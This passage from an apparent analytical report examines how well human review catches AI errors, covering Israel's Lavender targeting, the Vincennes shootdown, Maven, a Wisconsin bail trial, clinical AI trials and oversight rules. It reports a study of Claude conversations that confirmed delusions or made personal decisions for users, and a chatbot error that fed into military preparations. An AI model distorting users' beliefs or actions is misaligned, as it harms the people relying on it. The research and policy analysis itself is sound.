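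Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If officers approved targets because they trusted the machine too much, better training or more time might have helped. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, the deaths resulted from policy, and correcting the officers' trust would not have changed it. The accounts may also overlap, because commanders who accept a high error rate have less reason to demand careful checks.

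Without Lavender, the army would still have made mistakes in choosing targets, but its list would probably have been much shorter. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. If a slower human process marked 2,000 people and was wrong 20% of the time, it would wrongly mark 400. An AI system can therefore be more accurate than people and still endanger more civilians, so comparing error rates alone is not enough to show which is safer.

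### The *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack from the air. The investigators concluded that stress had led them to misread the data in a way that fitted this expectation. These findings do not quite support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

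Some of the crew may never have seen the correct data, rather than seeing and rejecting it. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a different aircraft, which was descending. According to a later explanation, anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the wrong plane.

The captain would have had less information without Aegis, but his decision might have been no worse. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. His ship had a less advanced combat system, but it was also outside the gun battle, so comparing the two ships cannot isolate the effect of Aegis.

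### What incident records can show

One well-documented incident can prove that a route to harm exists. If CNN's sources are right, the ship case shows that a chatbot's mistake can get through an intelligence service and lead to preparations for a military operation. Incidents can also show where a check worked or failed. In Minab, an analyst noticed that the site had become a school. The failure was in passing on that information, so better image recognition alone would not have fixed it.

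Incident records cannot show how often such failures happen. Dividing the one known school strike by the first day's 1,000 targets gives a rate of 0.1%, while dividing it by the first month's 13,000 gives less than 0.01%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because a mistaken strike on an empty building may never be investigated. The ship case became public only because people talked to reporters, and nobody outside the military knows how many similar reports officials caught earlier or acted on. The Petrov case became famous through similar selection.

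Successes are even harder to count. If an officer learns from Maven that a target is next to a hospital and cancels the strike, there are no victims and probably no news story. A collection of incidents will therefore make almost any system look harmful, even one that prevents more deaths than it causes.

Comparing outcomes before and after an AI system is adopted can help, but other things may have changed at the same time. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the US military began using Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. This is a useful answer to officials who say AI makes targeting more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon founded Project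 Maven.

A military could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of past intelligence reports against their original sources. If it found no serious errors in 300 AI-assisted reports, the true rate of serious errors in such reports would probably be below 1%. It would also need to check reports written without AI for comparison, since analysts make mistakes too.

### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

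Field trials can estimate the effect of advice by randomly withholding it. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first such trial of a pretrial risk score in the United States, in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decided whether to release the person on a written promise to return or to require cash bail. In about half of the 1,891 cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit another crime. This points system is much simpler than modern AI.

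Showing the judge the scores made little overall difference to bail decisions or to what people did after their arrest. The judge may have ignored the scores, or good and bad effects may have cancelled out. It is hard to tell which decisions were right, because nobody can observe whether someone kept in jail would have committed a crime if released.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around part of this problem. Because the court assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would not offend if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be detaining fewer of them unnecessarily. Treating cash bail as detention for simplicity, and counting both kinds of mistake equally, this gives:

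change in wrong decisions = change in releases followed by a crime − change in releases not followed by a crime

Suppose the judge releases 700 of 1,000 people without the scores, and 100 of them offend. With the scores, the judge releases 720 of another 1,000, and 105 offend. Releases followed by a crime rise by 5, and releases not followed by one rise by 15, from 600 to 615. The judge therefore makes 10 fewer wrong decisions with the scores (5 − 15 = −10).

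In the real trial, the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the scores alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge. Few other studies have tested what a human reviewer contributes to real decisions. The trial covered a single county and a simple tool, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would respond to a persuasive chatbot.

The same method could in principle work for preemptive strikes, where attacking also removes the chance to learn whether the attack was necessary. But the method requires hundreds of decisions, with the AI's advice randomly withheld from some, which is impossible for nuclear launches.

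### AI advice in working clinics

Medical trials can measure deaths directly. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that read patients' heart tracings and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference, about seven deaths per 1,000 patients, was only just statistically significant. These death rates include the effects of any false alarms and missed cases, so the trial is good evidence that these doctors did better with the system on balance.

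In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied a tool based on an OpenAI model in 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes during visits and interrupted them only when it detected a potentially serious problem. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped run the study, so it was partly evaluating its own product.

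At first, clinicians often left the tool's most serious warnings unresolved. They responded more often after Penda trained and encouraged them to use it. The result can therefore depend on how an organisation introduces a system as well as on the quality of the system's advice. A trial that ended after the first few weeks might have found no benefit.

Neither trial tested how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Planting dangerous errors would have put patients at risk, and the results combined the effects of the systems' own errors with their benefits. Trials of this size also cannot rule out rare disasters. About half of the Nairobi visits, or roughly 20,000, were with the tool. Even if none of them had involved a catastrophic mistake, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 6,700.

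### Conversations that lead to action

AI developers can search records of millions of real conversations, far more than any trial could include. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made a personal decision for the user. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. At a million conversations a day, the second rate would mean about 167 cases daily.

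Those figures describe conversations that could lead to harm, not harm that happened. In some cases there was evidence that users had acted. For example, some told Claude they regretted sending someone close to them a message it had written. These cases exclude users who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. As with incidents, there is no record of what the same people would have done without the chatbot.

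Records of use can also reveal people who want help causing harm. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an actor linked to Iran from using Claude to gather information on US naval forces and build targeting material. The actor had used Claude to help write software that tracked naval positions from public sources. Because the information was already public, Claude probably helped the actor more by saving time than by revealing secrets. An uplift trial could measure how much time it saved.

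### Rules that rely on human review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

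The main international text on military AI systems is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A draft UN text on autonomous weapons from May 2025 also calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce this bias. But Maven and the analyst's chatbot only gave advice, so rules on autonomous weapons might not apply to them.

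In the experiments described earlier, people often followed advice from systems they knew to be fallible, so awareness may not be enough. Requiring two reviewers is more promising if they work independently. If each misses 30% of errors, only 9% will get past both. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors, and close to 30% could still get through. Many people presumably read the report on the Chinese ship, but reading it was no substitute for checking its sources.

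US commanders also emphasise human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in the Minab strike. If so, the strike hit a school even though it met Cooper's standard. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

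A stricter rule could specify what the reviewer has to check. Reports could mark each AI-generated statement and name its original source, which would have made the error about the ship easier to find. Schuler notes that the Pentagon already has a principle that military AI should be traceable, but CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying AI-generated information. For air strikes, a rule could require someone to compare each target with a recent image. At ten minutes per target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day.
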